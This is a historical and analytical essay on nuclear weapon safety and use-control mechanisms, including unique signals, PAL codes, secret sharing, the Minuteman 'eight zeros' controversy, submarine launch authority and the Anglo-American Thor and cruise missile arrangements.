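The signal that closes a strong link is called a unique signal. According to Elliott, it is usually 24 steps long, with each step either A or B. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a maze with no way back. The switch advances with each correct step and locks up after a single wrong one.

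If a crash produced As and Bs as randomly as coin tosses, the chance of hitting the right pattern would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. Mueller and colleagues warn against relying on that figure because accidents are not that random. The layout of a circuit board or the order of wires in a cable may make damaged equipment produce repetitive sequences, and nobody can test every possible kind of wreckage. The researchers therefore choose a pattern that a biased source is even less likely to produce than a random source.

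Suppose that damaged wiring sends an A nine times out of ten. If the correct pattern were 24 As in a row, the wiring would produce it with a probability of

0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08, or about 1 in 12.

If the pattern has twelve As and twelve Bs, the probability is

0.9¹² × 0.1¹² ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³, or about 1 in 3.5 trillion.

Equal numbers are not enough, because a fault that alternated between A and B would produce twelve of each. The pattern also has to mix repeats and changes.

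The unique signal looks like a PAL code, but it is not secret. The pattern is unclassified and usually fixed for the life of the switch, which holds it in the shape of its steel teeth. Anyone who knows it and has the right equipment can send it. Accident safety doesn't require secrecy, only a pattern that an accident such as a lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. For the same reason, the signal that expresses a human decision to detonate must not be stored in the weapon, where damaged electronics might send it. A person has to enter it from outside.

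Modern weapons have two strong links. One responds to this human signal and the other to a signal that the weapon generates when it senses the right trajectory. Suppose that each link fails in 1 of every 1,000 severe accidents. Both fail together in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

accidents, which just meets the Pentagon's limit. But this multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one link does not make the failure of the other any more likely. If the second link fails in a tenth of the accidents that break the first, the combined chance is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times over the limit, although each link is as good as before. This is why the two links have different signal patterns and, ideally, different mechanisms.

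Human checks can fail together too. Anderson's example is a 2007 accident in which airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber. The storage crew had an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew did not look through the portholes that would have shown the warheads, and nobody at the control centre checked the numbers the driver called in. The navigator inspected only the wing with the harmless missiles. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours. If five people each independently miss an error one time in ten, all five should miss it only once in 100,000 times. But the airmen had been using an informal checklist of their own, and each could assume that somebody else had looked properly.

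Sandia has long insisted on keeping accident-safety devices separate from PALs. Both are switches that interrupt the arming circuits, but Stevens explains that they need to close at different times, so a combined device would have to sacrifice either safety or readiness. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, whereas a PAL switch should close as soon as possible after authorisation arrives, so that the weapon is ready.

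This conflict arose in practice on NATO alert aircraft. The F-4 fighter was too old to send the unique signal in flight to a newer version of the B61 bomb. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it at the last moment, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead switched the strong link out of the circuit when it loaded the bomb. The bombs therefore sat on alert in peacetime with the PAL locked but one of their two main safety devices out of use.

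The Pentagon's 1996 manual describes use control and safety as "inseparable", but in practice this is compatible with Sandia's rule. Although the devices are separate, someone still has to check that a change to one does not weaken the other.

### Who holds the codes

Anderson sums up the American rule as "authorization, environment, intent". Higher authority must permit the weapon's use, the weapon must detect that it is on its way to a target, and the commanding officer must choose to use it. The PAL enforces only authorisation.

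A PAL code is different from an order to fire. The order is a message with its own authentication codes, which let the recipients check that it is genuine. The President carries codes of this kind, which prove who is giving the order but do not unlock any weapon. Someone with the PAL code and access to the weapon can open the lock without an order, but the other safeguards remain. The people who control the PAL codes are supposed to authenticate an order before they release a code.

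Sandia's Leon Smith and Don Cotter went to Europe to help American officers set up the first system for managing and releasing codes. Many details are still secret, but PAL codes seem to be held at several headquarters below the President and, in normal times, above the crews beside the weapons. Elliott writes that for most aircraft, a secure site can keep the code until after take-off and then send it to the crew, who enter it from the cockpit. The B-1 bomber lacks the cockpit equipment for this, so its crew must unlock the PALs before take-off. A second coded switch then stops them from releasing the weapons until another code arrives.

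Deciding how many people should hold a code is difficult. If only one headquarters has it, an enemy could make the weapons useless by destroying that headquarters or cutting its communications, but the more people who have it, the more likely one of them is to lose, leak or misuse it. Some invented numbers show how quickly these risks change with the number of holders. Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance of leaking the code in peacetime and a 50 percent chance of being dead or out of contact when war comes.

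| Arrangement | Chance that the code leaks | Chance that nobody can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 50% |
| Five holders, each with the whole code | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Ten holders, each with the whole code | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| Ten holders, any two of whom can produce it | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The last arrangement does better on both counts than giving five people the whole code. It uses secret sharing, which the cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. In a simple version, the code is a point on the vertical axis of a graph, and a random sloping line runs through it. Each holder gets a different point on the line, away from the axis. One holder alone learns nothing about the code, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read the code where it crosses the axis. Other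 versions can require three people, or give senior officials more weight than generals.

According to Anderson, American planners became interested in such schemes in the late 1970s, when they feared that a Soviet strike might kill the national leadership and leave the weapons intact but locked. In a time of tension, a backup system would let certain combinations of officials or commanders unlock weapons. The figures in the table again assume that the holders are independent. Ten holders in one bunker are little better than one, because a single strike could kill them all, and a deputy who inherits a dead commander's share must not already have another.

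Codes sent to the troops also can't be withdrawn, so if a crisis ends without a war, dozens of people may know codes that were meant to stay at headquarters. If the codes can be changed in the field, the custodians can restore control without sending every weapon back to a factory. A technician who needs the code for one bomb during maintenance should not be able to work out the master code from it. Calculating an individual code from the master code must therefore be easy, and the reverse impractical. Anderson writes that American systems now use public-key cryptography for this.

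The current rules also cover tampering meant to keep a lock shut. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order approved in August, requires protection against "denial of authorized use" as well as unauthorised use. The department's staff and contractors must check suppliers for parts with malicious content, assess whether anyone has corrupted the codes, and record how they settle conflicts between safety, security and control.

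## Minuteman missiles, submarines and the conflict between readiness and restraint

None of the five programmes that Jerome Wiesner offered Kennedy in 1962 covered the long-range missiles in American silos or on submarines. American crews always held those weapons, so no ally could seize them. The Air Force and the Navy saw a coded lock on such a missile mostly as another part that could fail in a war. Until 1977, Minuteman crews could launch without receiving an unlock code from outside, and in 1994 the Navy's missile submarines still had no coded locks.

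### Two ways to fail

Political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. Specialists call the "always" side positive control, which guards against a failure to fire when ordered, and the "never" side negative control, which guards against firing without orders. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) treats the balance between them as one of two choices that shape a country's command system, along with how much authority leaders delegate to commanders.

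Most safeguards against unauthorised firing require somebody to meet a condition before the weapon will work. In a war, that condition may go unmet because people are dead or a radio is broken. The Minuteman, a long-range missile in an underground silo, is an example. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a once-classified history written for the Pentagon, describes squadrons of 50 missiles with five underground launch centres, any two of which could fire all 50.

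The risks in the following table are invented. Suppose each centre has an even chance of surviving until the order arrives, and each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever trying to launch without an order.

| Centres that must agree | Chance of failing to fire when ordered | Chance of firing without orders |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 1 in 200 |
| Two | 19% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three | 50% | 1 in 100 million |

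Requiring a third centre makes a rogue launch a thousand times less likely, but the squadron then fails to fire in half of all wars. An alternative is to keep the two-centre rule and also require a code from headquarters. If the code has a 10 percent chance of not arriving, the chance of failing to fire rises from 19 to 27 percent, but rogue crews also need to steal a code.

Better equipment can ease this choice. If thicker concrete gave each centre a 75 percent chance of survival, the original two-centre rule would fail less than 2 percent of the time, and a rogue launch would be no easier. So the trade-off holds for a given set of equipment, and a government can sometimes improve it by spending more. But it can't eliminate both risks, which is roughly what American politicians demanded. In a passage reprinted as *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan wrote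 that they had asked the military commands "to do the impossible".

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more closely than conventional ones, and call the result a trilemma. This demand differs slightly from "never", because a general who fires under authority that a President signed years earlier has obeyed the rules, but a soldier has still made the decision. Strict civilian control can also make the original dilemma worse, because the more a launch depends on one person in Washington, the more an enemy gains by killing that person.

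Feaver and Geers also think that in a war, officers may feel pressure to use their weapons before they lose them, while civilians may prefer to lose some weapons if that keeps the war from growing.

### The eight zeros

The Minuteman entered service during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and within five years the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, had about a thousand of them. Outside experts had already worried about the launch system. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), by a group under James Fletcher of the Space General Corporation, recommended a separate "launch enable system" that would keep each missile disabled until an enabling order arrived over the main alert network. It also recommended that the equipment at the silos erase its codes if anyone broke into it, and that a barrier keep the two officers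 in a launch centre from seeing each other during a launch. The committee thought designers could have included all the safety features it recommended two or three years earlier.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a memorandum of August 10, deferred the separate decision on whether to install a coded lock until officials had considered a feasibility report.

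Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary when the locks were installed, told Bruce Blair in January 2004 that he remembered seeing to the installation personally. Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) says he replied that the locks had been installed but everyone knew the combination. SAC had set it to eight zeros, and the launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had dialled in anything else. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara said, and asked who had authorised it.

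The story spread, and the House Armed Services Committee eventually asked the Air Force whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the answer that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with extracts from Air Force manuals. In the version in force from June 1973, the launch panel had eight thumbwheels normally set to 00000000. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch 45 degrees, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 version has a new panel and a new step in which the crew inserts an unlock code before turning the switch.

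Blair has much the stronger argument on the practical question. According to SAC's official history for 1977, which he quotes, the first aim of a programme called Rivet Save was to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre. If SAC had to remove the code in 1977, the crews must have had it until then.

It is less clear whether the zeros were the code. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. The equipment may have stored a real code, and the zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials, in which case the Air Force's denial could be literally true. Blair, who had worked with the panel, maintained that the missiles would not accept a launch command without the zeros. Either way, a crew could unlock its missiles without anything from outside.

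The manuals do not explain why SAC chose zeros. Blair says SAC cared more about getting wartime orders carried out than about preventing unauthorised launches, and meant to circumvent the lock. That is plausible, but he produces no order to prove it. His personal knowledge begins in 1972, so for the 1960s he relies on the absence of unlock codes from earlier manuals.

According to Nextgov, he accused SAC of violating the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive. The directive covered weapons for NATO commands, so SAC can hardly have broken its literal terms with missiles based in the United States.

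Even with the code set to zeros, one officer could not start a war alone. An unauthorised launch needed four people, two in each of two launch centres. Blair adds that crews routinely slept on duty, in breach of the two-person rule, which weakened even that check. Civilian control had still failed, however unlikely a rogue launch was, because McNamara believed in a safeguard that the crews knew did not work. Feaver and Geers warn that gaps can develop between what political leaders think military doctrine is and what officers understand it to be.

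### Submarines without coded locks

The Navy had a better case for doing without locks. A submarine at sea is very hard to capture and carries no foreign guards or pilots. Launching its missiles took several keys and the participation of most of the crew, who heard the order over the public address system, so an unauthorized launch would have required a large conspiracy. The Navy did use PALs on some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, when it brought them ashore.

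The other part of the case concerned radio. Sea water blocks most radio signals, and the extremely low frequencies that penetrate it carry only about one bit a minute after error correction. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so it would have taken about 40 minutes to send that way. Other channels were faster, but a submarine might not be able to receive them when it needed to.

In the late 1980s Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game about the Polaris submarine, set out the naval objection to putting PALs on Trident, the newer missile submarine, in The Submarine Review's *Discussions*. He was answering advocates of the idea who had held a conference at Harvard in February 1986. Miller argued that if a lock made Trident considerably less reliable, the country would rely on it less for deterrence, and both peace and the Navy would suffer. He acknowledged that money was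 also at stake, since a more successful system would attract a larger share of the defence budget. He did not estimate the loss of reliability, and suggested that some young lieutenants work it out.

Other submariners undercut the argument about radio. The Naval Submarine League published a rebuttal of the "myth" that submarine communications were few, fragile and one-way. Its author insisted that they were redundant. If so, a code would have had a good chance of reaching a submarine.

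How much a lock reduces reliability depends on what a crew should do if it hears nothing. If the crew may fire only on an order, it needs a message anyway, and the same message can carry the code. Blair notes that a launch order with its unlock code is about as long as a tweet. In that case the lock adds little risk of failure beyond a garbled digit or a mechanical fault. But if the Navy wants the crew to retaliate after Washington has been destroyed and the radio has gone silent, a lock that needs a code from Washington would prevent it from doing so.

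The change came after the Cold War. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security organisation, a 1992 government review of fail-safe measures singled out coded control devices as an area for improvement. *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1994) reports that the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy recommended such devices on all nuclear weapon systems, "including submarines", by 1997. Defence Secretary William Perry connected the review's adjustments to the end of the Cold War and the smaller role of nuclear weapons. That suggests the Navy never quite lost the argument about reliability, but a small loss of readiness mattered less once a surprise Soviet attack was no longer the main worry.

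Under the resulting system, as *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes it, a submarine crew receives an unlock code with its launch order and compares it with a code in a safe. Two senior officers then take the firing key from another safe. For both submarine and silo missiles, technicians unlock the PALs in the warheads before fitting the warheads to the missiles, so a missile on alert needs only the launch system's code.

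### Authority given in advance

A President can also prepare for a break in the chain of command by deciding beforehand who may fire and when. In 1957 Eisenhower issued instructions, parts of which he wrote himself, that let the armed forces use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the President or a stand-in. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held some authority of this kind between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's. General Norstad, the NATO commander, held it during the Cuban crisis in case the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

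Delegation is attractive because it prevents an enemy from disarming the country by killing its leaders. Feaver and Geers compare it with the alternatives and find it simple and nearly free. The legal line of succession runs through the Vice President and the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and a nuclear attack might kill most of them within minutes. Passing command automatically from officer to officer is faster but legally doubtful, and could produce several "presidents" at once if communications were intermittent. Delegation keeps legal authority with the President, who can set narrow conditions and take back control once communications are restored.

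Delegation is also hard to combine with a lock. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander who must act after losing all contact with Washington needs everything required to issue a valid order, including any codes. That commander could also make an unauthorised order look valid to all subordinates. Delegation therefore helps with "always" but weakens both "never" and civilian control, and the government has to trust the commander's integrity.

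The case for delegating authority is stronger for air defence. A nuclear anti-aircraft missile is useful only for a short time, and it would explode mostly over American or Canadian territory. Firing one by mistake would be less likely to start a larger war than firing a missile at Moscow. But the delegations went beyond air defence. Under a plan called Furtherance, the instructions provided in some circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President was dead or missing. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the instructions to allow a response against only one country and to rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

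Wainstein and colleagues describe a more limited arrangement at SAC. From February 1961, SAC kept an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air at all times, with a general aboard. Under rules adopted in December 1964, the general became SAC's acting commander if the aircraft lost contact with the ground and the crew saw a nuclear explosion over headquarters. The general could then put the forces on a higher alert, but could send them to attack only on a valid message from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

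The Pentagon also considered ways to protect the President better, including a command centre 3,000 to 4,000 feet underground near the Pentagon, deep enough to survive direct hits. Even a 50-person version would have cost about $310 million to build, when the proposed five-year budget for the whole national command system was $850 million. The Joint Chiefs doubted that its communications would survive, and the White House did not go ahead. Wainstein and colleagues write that delegation was either out of the question or "too hot to handle" for the planners of the national command system, though Presidents had been delegating for years.

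In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the old delegations. SAC took the enable codes out of its launch centres the following year. The plan and the removal are consistent, because removing the codes makes little sense if commanders are supposed to be able to fire without Washington. No public document shows that one caused the other, and it isn't publicly known whether any delegation remains. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate early in a crisis, which is also when their leaders have most reason to fear losing contact.

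### What made locks acceptable

The services came to see that locks could also help readiness. Weapons stored together are easy to guard but also easy to destroy. If an enemy has ten missiles and the bombers are at ten bases, one salvo may destroy them all. If the bombers are spread over thirty airfields, twenty airfields survive, but someone could steal or misuse a bomb at any of the thirty, and most have fewer guards and worse telephones. Locks let commanders disperse the bombs in a crisis and still control their use.

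SAC had faced this problem in October 1962. The Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened its crowded bases in the American South-East, and it had no system to warn of an attack from that direction. It therefore sent loaded B-47 bombers to civilian airports for the first time. Wainstein and colleagues record serious gaps in the plans for getting communications equipment to those airfields, and delays in linking them to Looking Glass. Dispersal made the bombers safer from attack but harder to command, and SAC's bombers did not get coded controls until the 1970s.

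The Air Force finally activated the Minuteman locks because they allowed cheaper staffing. SAC wanted fewer launch crews, so each crew would be on duty more often, and it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. This undermined the two-person rule, and Rivet Save compensated by requiring a code from outside. Blair had been pressing the Air Force since 1974 to activate the locks as protection against terrorists, but the official history gives the sleeping officer as the reason.

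People who expect a lock to fail them, and get nothing in return for it, have good reason to leave it open, and they usually control its daily operation. SAC made the Minuteman lock ineffective without breaking or removing it. An inspector who asked whether the missiles had a lock would have been truthfully told yes, and would have had to watch a crew go through the launch checklist to discover that the lock did nothing.

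A President could undo the present system in much the same way. Blair and colleagues explain that for a limited strike, crews receive a selective code, much like the group codes on PALs. But a President about to board a helicopter, unsure whether the radio will work in an hour, may want to approve follow-up strikes as well. Sending the universal code, which unlocks everything, would allow those strikes even if contact were lost, but crews and command posts could then launch more weapons without asking again. Locking the weapons again after the fighting stopped would mean delivering new codes. That often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines would need days or weeks just to get back to port.

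## Thor missiles in Britain and the two-key launch

Every check on the Minuteman and the missile submarines was American. The Thor missiles that the United States supplied to Britain in the late 1950s had an American and a British officer at the launch controls, each with his own key. Many dual-key arrangements in NATO involved no actual key, so Thor is the best case for seeing what a physical key could do.

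### Who owned what

*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) counts 60 Thors in Britain, three at each of 20 sites (four main bases and sixteen satellite stations). Each carried a 1.44-megaton warhead and could fly 1,500 miles. The first were ready in June 1959 and the whole force by April 1960.

The two governments had agreed the terms on February 22, 1958. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958) sets them out in a ten-point memorandum. Britain would own the missiles as soon as it could operate them, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) would man them. The warheads would stay in "full United States ownership, custody and control". Launching would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". After five years, either government could end the arrangement with six months' notice.

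In the last week of drafting, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had removed a provision that would have kept the agreement in force indefinitely, and another that would have let Americans man the first squadron if the British were not yet trained. The American draft also tied the joint decision closely to NATO's promise that an attack on one member is an attack on all. In Macmillan's version, the governments would bear that promise in mind but decide "in the light of the circumstances at the time", which made it easier for Britain to say no.

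Negotiators had covered the keys in a separate technical agreement, first drafted in January 1958, rather than in the memorandum. The Labour opposition was then attacking the government for knowing too little about American nuclear operations in Britain and having too little control over them. The government had asked for a paragraph that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any later missiles on American bases. The word "appear" suggests that it wanted to reassure voters at least as much as it wanted to control the missiles.

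### The launch

A launch took about 15 minutes. One of the RAF's launch control officers described five phases:

1. The crew checked the equipment and the target data and began the countdown.
2. They drew back the shelter, raised the missile upright and entered the target.
3. They loaded the fuel and rechecked the target data and valves.
4. They switched the missile to its own power and topped up the liquid oxygen.
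5. They received authenticated launch codes, the two officers turned their keys, and the engine started.

The British key started the missile's launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. If the British officer refused, the missile stayed where it was. If the American refused, the warhead stayed unarmed, and a missile that somehow left the ground would not have produced a nuclear explosion. Each officer took orders from his own side. The American order came from the Strategic Air Command through an American air division, and the British one from the Air Ministry through the RAF's Bomber Command. (The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey came under NATO's commander instead.)

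The two keys controlled only the last step of a launch. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross of Bomber Command had 59 of the 60 Thors at 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The Americans must have known, since their own officers worked with the squadrons, but dual-key control gave them no say over the missiles' readiness.

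### How strong were the two vetoes?

The original plan was to store the warheads separately and fit them to the missiles in a crisis. Preparing the missiles would have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an airbase in Suffolk, or 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. The decision in May 1960 to keep the warheads on the missiles removed the Americans' best safeguard, the distance between the two.

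Christian Herter, who had signed the American note in 1958, was Secretary of State by then. A letter to him that month described the legal difficulty. If holding one of two firing keys gave the United States exclusive custody of a warhead, the ally holding the other key could claim it too.

The two-key device had faults. In 1960 an RAF officer leaned on the American keyway and armed a Thor by accident. The manufacturer and the US Air Force began correcting the problem in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system.

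Thor never had PALs, so a British crew did not need a secret code to arm the warhead. British crews operated the missiles on British airfields, and the launch procedure involved one American, whose key was normally kept in a safe. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a crew could have armed a missile in a crisis, though they know of none that considered it. They find it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal. The one American would have had to take over the launch site and carry out a countdown that needed a trained crew.

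The vetoes were unequal, and the keys were not the main reason. Britain's veto would have been nearly as strong without a British key, because the RAF had the missiles and the crews. The American veto depended much more on the key, and on Britain's unwillingness to steal from its most important ally. American officials worried little about the British but a great deal about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Time described newspaper photographs of an American major with the Thor keys hanging from his neck, and of the switch they fitted, marked "War" and "Peace". The pictures were meant to reassure people, but in a sense they exaggerated what the keys did.

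### What Britain got for it

The Air Ministry was sceptical about Thor because it feared that accepting an American missile would threaten Blue Streak, the more advanced missile Britain was developing. But Blue Streak was years away, and the Americans were offering Thor almost at once. They also paid for the missiles and for training British crews in America. Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, told the Commons that Britain's share of the capital cost would be about £10 million (Hansard, 1958).

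Politics mattered more. In 1956 Britain had invaded Egypt to regain the Suez Canal, and American pressure had forced it to withdraw. Macmillan became prime minister soon afterwards, and Thor gave him a way to repair relations with the United States. He and Eisenhower agreed on the missiles in principle at Bermuda in March 1957. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, the Americans were much keener to put missiles in Europe. Sir Harold Caccia, the British ambassador, hoped to turn their alarm "to our special advantage".

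Britain most wanted nuclear cooperation, which Congress had cut off with the McMahon Act after the war. According to Hansard, John Biggs-Davison, a member of Parliament, told the government in May 1958 that many members had accepted Thor only on the understanding that Congress would revise the act. Congress did so that summer. The UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958), signed on July 3, restored cooperation on atomic energy for defence. One member's complaint doesn't prove there was a formal bargain, but it shows that people at Westminster connected Thor with the revision of the act.

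Britain could also accept an American veto over Thor because it had its own bombs and aircraft to drop them. If Washington refused to turn its key, Britain could still send its bombers. George Brown, Labour's defence spokesman, correctly objected in 1958 that Britain would have a good deal less control over Thor than over its bombers. A later defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, said that Thor was "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent" and used this as a reason to get rid of it. The last Thors came off operational duty in August 1963. France wanted the same independence and refused to have American-controlled missiles on its soil.

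### Cruise missiles without a British key

In December 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet ones. Britain agreed to take 160 cruise missiles, which the United States would own and operate. Unlike Thor, these missiles would have no British key. Peter Blaker, a defence minister, said this was Britain's own decision, "taken in the interests of saving costs", according to Hansard (1981).

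The government relied instead on an understanding that Clement Attlee had reached with President Truman in 1951 and Winston Churchill had reaffirmed in 1952. It made the use of American bases in an emergency "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments "in the light of circumstances at the time". The Thor agreement had contained nearly the same promise, but Britain had also owned the Thor missiles.

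William Rodgers, a former Labour defence minister, argued for a key in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1983). He supported NATO's decision, but wanted the President and the Prime Minister to decide separately, with each decision passed down its own chain of command and carried out by its own personnel. He noted that the Thor agreement covered the decision to "launch", whereas the 1952 text covered the "use" of bases, and asked whether "use" included arming and firing a missile. Blaker would not go into detail. David Penhaligon, a Liberal, was more worried that a "maverick" President could fire the missiles from British soil whatever the British government thought, and he wanted the Prime Minister to have a "physical 'No'".

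(Rodgers also told the House that the Thor system was based on the PAL. It was not, and people have confused the two ever since.)

Blaker replied that in every dual-key system so far, the host country had owned the missile, aircraft or gun. He said Britain could have had such a system by buying and manning the cruise missiles, but this would have cost hundreds of millions of pounds and required more than 1,000 extra servicemen. He saw no need for it because he considered the existing understanding satisfactory. Rodgers doubted that Britain would have to buy anything, and under his questioning Blaker admitted that the government had not raised the matter with Washington again. Blaker was right about the earlier systems, but that didn't prove a British lock on an American missile was impossible. The United States had been putting its own locks on weapons carried by allied aircraft for twenty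 years.

In private, ministers had other reasons. The UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), secret minutes of a meeting that Margaret Thatcher chaired on March 8, records a long discussion in which cost does not come up as an objection. Ministers thought that asking for a key would suggest that Britain wanted to restrain the United States, when the missiles were meant to tie America to Europe's defence. They also thought that a missile either government could stop would deter the Soviet Union less. If Washington decided that Britain had lost confidence in it, it might help less with Trident, the submarine missile that Britain was buying. If Britain asked for a key, Italy would too. West Germany could not seek one, for reasons of domestic politics, and would take the missiles only if another European country took them on similar terms. A British request might therefore undo the whole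 NATO decision.

These are serious arguments, though the last depends on a chain of guesses about other governments. They also show that a physical veto can be politically difficult even when the hardware is cheap. Timing was part of the trouble. In 1958 the key came with the missile, and American law required the warhead to stay under American control anyway, so nobody could take offence. By 1983 Britain had accepted the cruise missiles without a key, and asking for one would have looked like an accusation.

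Thatcher's government tried to make the promise firmer. British and American officials revised a secret 1958 agreement on how the two leaders would reach a joint decision. Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, notes that the original was not binding. Hansard records that Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, had used the phrase "joint control" in a written answer in February. American officials objected to it and wanted "joint decision".

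According to Hansard, Thatcher told Parliament on May 12, 1983, that no nuclear weapon would be fired or launched from British territory without the Prime Minister's agreement. Two weeks later, Ronald Reagan put it more loosely in answer to a journalist. *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* (Burr 2021) quotes him as saying, "This constitutes a sort of veto power, doesn't it?" Reagan added that the United States would never act unilaterally with any of its allies on this.

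That October, shortly before the missiles were due, American forces invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country. Thatcher's government had misread American intentions and was ridiculed in Parliament and the press. The invasion did not help public trust in promises about nuclear weapons, though it broke none.

### Britain's own weapons

Britain never put PALs on its submarine missiles. In November 2007 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that submarine commanders could launch them without a code from the government. It also reported on the nuclear bombs that the RAF kept until 1998. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a crew armed one by turning a bicycle lock key, and the bomb itself had no other security.

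The Ministry of Defence did not dispute the report in public. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) quotes the ministry's statement that PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" to Trident. A Trident launch needed key people from a crew of 150, and the commanding officers would have to satisfy themselves that the order came from the Prime Minister. This answer is reasonable for submarines but does not address bombs that one person with a simple key could arm. For those, Britain must have relied on guards, procedure and the character of its airmen.

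The size of the crew does not fully explain why the submarines lack PALs, since the US Navy used the same argument for decades and then adopted coded devices anyway. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who had been responsible for this policy at the ministry, gives a better reason. He writes in *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) that there are no PALs, "either physical or electronic", because of the policy of "last resort". Each new Prime Minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine. The commander may open it only if an attack has destroyed the government, and only after a long series of checks. If the letter orders retaliation, the crew must be able to fire with nobody left in London to send a code, so each submarine sails with everything it needs for a launch.

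Britain is small enough for a few warheads to destroy its government, so it has more reason than the United States to fear that nobody would be left alive to open a lock. Without such a lock, civilian control at sea depends on the crew. Britain had earlier placed similar trust in its air force. Twigge and Scott write that without permissive action links (PALs), the head of Bomber Command had "de facto control" of the country's strategic weapons and authority to attack the Soviet Union in certain conditions.

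Gower thought it extremely unlikely that Britain would again have nuclear weapons outside its submarines. But according to Jinks in *Resolution Tempered With Restraint*, the government has since decided to buy F-35A aircraft so that the RAF can carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. Unless American law changes, those bombs will stay in American custody, and the United States will again be able to stop a British mission by refusing consent.

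### A key and a promise

Penhaligon was thinking of a President who had changed his mind about consulting Britain. Unlike a promise, a British key would have stopped such a President from launching the missiles in Britain. Ministers thought such a President "hardly conceivable" and noted that he would have little need of those missiles, because the United States had many other nuclear weapons under its sole control. For the same reason, a British key could not have kept Britain out of a nuclear war, even if it prevented a launch from British soil.

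The promise covered every American nuclear weapon based in the country, including those on aircraft, whereas a key would have covered only the cruise missiles. But it was weaker than a key because the Prime Minister might not learn of a breach until the missiles had been launched. To address this, ministers planned to add about 200 RAF personnel to the 220 already promised for the force guarding the missiles, which would make it up to two-thirds British. They also discussed having the Prime Minister's consent sent separately to the base, so that an order to fire would not be valid until that consent arrived.

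NATO's American commander would have authority to move the missiles off their bases in an emergency without asking. At a second meeting, on March 28, Heseltine proposed that the RAF officer with the missiles and the ministry's police at the gates should report any such move to London at once, so the government could try to have the order changed. According to the UK Cabinet minutes, these instructions "would not be made known to the Americans".

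## Why Italy, Turkey and West Germany accepted weapons the United States controlled

Britain could accept an American veto over Thor missiles because it had nuclear weapons of its own. Italy, Turkey and West Germany had none, so if the United States refused consent, their aircraft and missiles would have no nuclear bombs or warheads to carry. All three governments accepted the arrangement anyway, and Turkey objected when the United States later wanted to remove some of the weapons.

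### The offer of 1957

The Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up the plan in November 1957, the month after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the United States would supply the warheads and the people to look after them, while each ally would provide the storage sites, protect them from outside attack and house the American personnel. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles presented the offer to NATO's heads of government in December. If war came, the United States would release the warheads to NATO's supreme commander, an American general, for allied forces to use.

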